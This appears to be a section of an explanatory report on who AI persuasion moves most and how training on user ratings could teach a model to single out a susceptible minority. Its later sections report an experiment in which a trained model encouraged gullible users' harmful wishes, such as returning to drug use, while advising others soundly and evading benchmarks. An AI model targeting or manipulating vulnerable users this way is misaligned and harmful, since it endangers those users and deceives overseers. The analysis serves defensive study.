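The effect of a conversation on one person is the difference between her opinion afterwards and the opinion she would have had without it. Researchers can observe only one of these opinions. Comparing her answers before and after the conversation doesn't isolate its effect, because people's answers also change for other reasons. If changes in the control group average zero with an SD of 10 points, about 2% of that group will move at least 20 points towards the AI's position without having heard its arguments.

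Random assignment reveals the average effect because the wandering cancels out across a large group. It also gives a clue about the spread. If everyone moved 2 points, changes would vary as much in the persuaded group as in the control group. If 5% moved 40 points, and they were no more changeable than anyone else, the variance would grow by

0.05 × 0.95 × 40² = 76

and the SD of the changes would rise from 10 to about 13. A large experiment can detect that, but it can't show which people made up the 5%.

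The conspiracy experiments suggest that a minority of people can account for much of an average change. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, which accounts for at least 6.4 points (16% of 40) of the 12.1-point average fall. Among those who heard the case for it, 7% moved that far, which accounts for at least 2.8 points of the 13.6-point average rise. Without a control group, researchers can't tell how many of these large changes the AI caused, although a 40-point change would rarely happen by chance.

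To find out who moves most, researchers usually compare the average effect in different groups. This takes many more people than measuring the overall average. If a share p of participants belongs to a group, then estimating the gap between their effect and everyone else's as precisely as the overall average takes

1 / (p × (1 − p))

times as many participants. That is 4 times as many for a group that makes up half the sample and 21 times as many for a group of 5%. The gap is usually also smaller than the average effect, and halving the gap quadruples the number again. An experiment that needs 1,000 people to detect an average effect of 4 points would need 4,000 to detect a 4-point gap between men and women, and 16,000 to detect a 2-point gap.

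Testing many groups also produces false positives, since about one test in 20 will pass the usual significance threshold by chance. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared human persuaders with the AI one by one, three of the 318 individual estimates appeared to show a person beating the AI. Chance would have produced about 16 such results if every person had been exactly as persuasive as the AI.

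### Groups that researchers chose in advance

Listing the groups before looking at the results is the best protection against chance findings. For their 2026 comparison of AI with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues specified in advance 49 groups, based on 14 demographic, political and psychological ways of dividing participants. The AI had a statistically significant lead over the human persuaders in 45 of them, of between 3.3 and 9.0 pp. It may also have led in the other four, because a real lead can miss the significance threshold in a small group.

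Only two of the 14 characteristics reliably changed the size of the lead after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The lead was 8.7 pp among people whose starting view was relatively unfavorable to the position (the 25th percentile) and 3.7 pp among those who already leaned towards it (the 75th). It was 7.0 pp among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 pp among those who knew more.

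These figures measure the AI's lead over human persuaders, not how far it moved people. That lead could be small in a group that the AI moved a long way, if human persuaders moved it a long way too. The results are good evidence that the AI's advantage is widespread, but weaker evidence about who is easiest to persuade.

### People who start out opposed

In their 2025 *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the average conversation with the AI moved people who initially disagreed with its position by 15.2 percentage points, compared with 9.4 points among all participants. In the conversations designed for maximum persuasion, people who initially disagreed also moved about 1.6 times as far as participants overall.

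Opponents can move more than other people without being more gullible. Under the weighting rule from the campaign studies, everyone moves the same fraction of the distance to the message. If that fraction is 19%, someone who starts 50 points away moves 9.5 points and someone who starts 80 points away moves 15.2.

Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in the elections they studied. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that talking to the chatbots strengthened the views of people who already agreed with the chatbots, but appeared to have more effect on people who initially opposed the chatbots' candidate. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, strong partisans moved too, as committed believers did in the 2024 conspiracy study.

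Strong opponents may still be the least likely to reverse their verdict. Under the same 19% rule, someone who starts at 10 out of 100 moves 17 points but remains opposed at 27, while someone who starts at 45 moves only 10 points and ends up in favor at 55. When evaluators must choose between two answers, those closest to the dividing line are the most likely to change their choice, even though their opinions shift less.

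### Trust, confidence and personality

Other findings come from analyses that looked for patterns instead of testing a list of predictions. Costello and colleagues pooled their four conspiracy experiments and used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that searches many characteristics at once for those that predict the size of the effect. They measured the swing, the gap in belief change between people who heard the case for a theory and people who heard the case against it. The estimated swing was 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 points in the most movable.

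| Characteristic | Link with the effect of the conversation |
|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 5.4 points more per SD |
| Frequent use of AI | 4.2 points less |
| Education | 1.6 points less, barely significant |
| Sex | Women moved 4.1 points more when the AI argued against a theory, with no clear difference when it argued for one |
| Age, race, religiosity, political views | No reliable link |

The swing also varied by theory. It was 38.7 points for the claim that the September 11 attacks were an inside job and 18.3 for the claim of a cover-up at Area 51, an American military base. Some of the difference between people may therefore come from the theories they chose to discuss.

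The link with trust is the most credible of these, because DiGiuseppe and Robison changed trust directly with their warning about ChatGPT's bias, and persuasion fell. But doubts about AI don't always make people harder to persuade. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people who knew more about AI trusted its competence less, yet a conversation with it changed their confidence in experts about as much as it changed other people's. None of the Big Five personality traits, such as openness and agreeableness, predicted the change either.

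*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found no significant differences by sex or age in spoken conversations with an AI, but it had only about 150 people in each condition and could have missed modest ones. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites a study of deceptive AI arguments in which the effects depended on a person's prior stance, knowledge of the topic and involvement in it. These findings fit the results on starting attitude and knowledge better than they fit any explanation based on personality.

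People's confidence in their answers also affects how often an AI persuades them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which participants answered 30 questions that had right answers, on subjects such as physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually an AI, that argued for an assigned answer, and answered again. The table shows the estimated share of people whom the AI persuaded when it disagreed with them.

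| Participant's first answer | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 82% | 60% |
| Wrong | 83% | 77% |

A later analysis of all four experiments found that confidence protected people from persuasion more when they were right, but that the AI still persuaded most confident people to give up a right answer. Before the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues predicted that advisers would persuade confident participants more often when arguing for the truth. Human advisers did, succeeding 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones. The AI succeeded 78% and 63% of the time, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

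Participants in the first three experiments completed a questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion. Scores predicted little within any one experiment, but in the pooled data, people who scored one SD higher were 3.9 pp more likely to be persuaded. Most of this link came from need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy thinking hard. People with a high need for cognition were harder to persuade.

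These modest links seem at odds with the fear of microtargeting, which means choosing different messages for different people. Microtargeting works only if groups respond differently to the same message, and researchers dispute whether they do, as *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) notes. But some people can be much easier to persuade than others even if the same arguments work best on everyone. Personalization would then add little persuasion, as in the *Science* study, though an optimizer could still use knowledge of who is easily persuaded to decide when to use a misleading argument.

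### What a persuadable minority does to ratings

An optimizer may gain more from moving everyone slightly or from moving a few people a lot, depending on how good its answers are. Suppose evaluators compare a persuasive answer with a plain one, and the difference they perceive between the two answers varies across evaluators with an SD of 20 points. The table shows how often the persuasive answer wins.

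| Effect of the persuasive answer | Both answers equally good | Persuasive answer 30 points worse |
|---|---|---|
| Moves nobody | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| Moves everyone by 2 points | 54.0% | 8.1% |
| Moves 5% of evaluators by 40 points | 52.4% | 9.8% |

When the answers are equally good, shifting everyone slightly wins more comparisons than shifting an easily moved minority by 40 points, because a 40-point shift is more than an evaluator needs to change a close judgment. When the persuasive answer is much worse, a small shift rarely changes an evaluator's choice, so large shifts in the minority win more comparisons. Even then, the worse answer loses about 90% of comparisons, so a reward model trained on all the ratings would still score it lower.

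That protection fails if the AI can tell who is rating. Among the 5%, the worse answer wins 69% of the time. An AI that gave them the worse answer and everyone else the better one would get higher ratings than an AI that gave everyone the same answer.

### An experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training would lead a model to that strategy. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small open model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other AI models played the users and rated its replies thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the cycle until ratings stopped rising.

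In one task, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful wish, such as returning to drug use. Most rated sound advice highly, but a minority rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the wish. Background text described the minority as easily convinced or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when the minority made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes and to give everyone else appropriate advice.

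Training can teach a model to treat gullible users differently even if they are only 2% of users. Suppose encouragement scores +1 with a gullible user and −1 with anyone else, and sound advice scores the reverse. Giving everyone sound advice earns an average of 0.96, and tailoring the reply to the user earns 1.00, a gain that a developer watching average satisfaction would barely notice. But training compares possible replies to the same user, so in conversations with gullible users encouragement scores 2 points higher than sound advice, whatever the other 98% prefer.

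When 2% of users were gullible, standard benchmarks of sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the change, because the model scored the same on them as before training. Mixing in safety training, up to three-quarters of the data, hardly reduced the harmful behavior. Removing conversations that another AI judged harmful worked better in some tasks, but in a ticket-booking task the model learned to talk users out of booking instead of lying about failed bookings.

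The experiment made gullible users unusually easy to recognise. With the scores above, encouragement raises the expected score only if the user is more likely than not to be gullible. If 2% of users are gullible, a clue must be at least 49 times (98 divided by 2) as common among them as among other users. For example, if half of gullible users showed the clue, no more than about 1% of other users could show it. The required ratio would be lower if other users disliked a bad reply less than gullible users liked it. Williams and colleagues report that the result didn't depend on the exact wording of the background text, or even on calling the users gullible, but real users rarely come with any such description.

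### What is known about real users

No published experiment seems to have trained a model on real users' ratings and then checked whether it learned to single out a susceptible minority. Williams and colleagues say such a test would be costly and could raise ethical problems. They instead cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which trained models misled human evaluators, as a conservative estimate of what could happen with users. That support is weaker now that the re-run has exposed flaws in the experiment's training setup.

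There is evidence for parts of the process. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users tended to approve of conversations that could distort their beliefs or actions. Severe cases were far rarer than 2%, though, and the study doesn't show that training caused them. In the Princeton audit, ChatGPT's slant varied slightly with its memory of the user, so a product can already respond differently to different people without anyone asking it to.

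A model may also be able to detect when persuasion is working. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) used linear probes, simple programs that read a model's internal activity, to identify the points in a conversation where persuasion succeeded or failed. The probes could also estimate the personality of the person being persuaded. Those estimates may not help much in finding people who are easily moved, if personality predicts persuasion as poorly as *Personalized to Persuade* suggests. Signs of agreement or doubt during the conversation are probably better clues.

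OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered enough people to draw many complaints. An update that flattered only 2% of users would have drawn far fewer.

### Are evaluators harder to persuade than other people?

Developers typically choose evaluators for their language skills, knowledge or agreement with reference answers. Some of these criteria may favor people who are harder to persuade, but the measured links are small. The difference by education is 1.6 points, compared with more than 20 points between the most and least movable quarters of participants.

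Experience with AI could make people easier or harder to persuade. Frequent users were more resistant in the conspiracy experiments, but people who choose to work with AI may trust it more. Someone one SD above average in both AI use and trust in AI would be about 1 point easier to move than average (5.4 for trust minus 4.2 for use).

Evidence on expertise is mixed. In the 2026 comparison, the AI's lead was smaller among people who knew more about an issue, but expertise in the subject didn't predict resistance in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. This may be because they chose questions that most people find counterintuitive. Students in a preliminary test got only 47% of them right, about what guessing would achieve. An expert's general knowledge may help little with such questions.

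Evaluators could also become more resistant through experience, but probably only if they learn when they were wrong. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues gave some participants the right answer after each conversation. When the AI later disagreed with them, these participants followed it 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% if it had always been wrong. Among participants who never saw the right answers, 48% was the rate of following an AI that was always wrong. Rating work is like this second condition unless a developer mixes in questions with known answers and tells evaluators the results.

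### What panels and screening can do

A majority vote protects against a persuadable minority when an answer is clearly bad. In the earlier table, the much worse answer won 9.8% of comparisons when it moved 5% of evaluators by 40 points. With a majority vote of three evaluators, it wins only 2.7%. But voting strengthens any lead above 50%, including one that comes from a weakness all evaluators share. If the two answers are equally good, voting raises the persuasive one's win rate from 52.4% to 53.6%, and if that answer moves everyone by 2 points, from 54% to 56%.

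Screening evaluators with a questionnaire would reduce persuasion very little. If susceptibility scores are normally distributed and a developer drops the top tenth of evaluators, the average score of the rest is about 0.2 SD lower. Given the link Jones and colleagues found, this would lower the rate of persuasion by only 0.8 percentage points.

Dropping evaluators who often disagree with their colleagues removes the easily persuaded only while they are a minority. Showing evaluators persuasive wrong answers and checking who is misled should work better, because it measures directly how easily each one is persuaded.

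An AI usually knows nothing about the paid evaluators who judge its answers, so it can't single out the susceptible ones. Williams and colleagues consider this an important protection. Evaluators lose it when they judge conversations they wrote themselves, as some developers have asked them to.

Ordinary users who rate their own conversations don't have this protection, so a developer who trains on their ratings has to look for targeting directly. Williams and colleagues recommend reading suspicious replies from the training conversations, because a general benchmark may never include the cues that trigger the behavior. Outside testers usually can't do this, since only the developer has those conversations.
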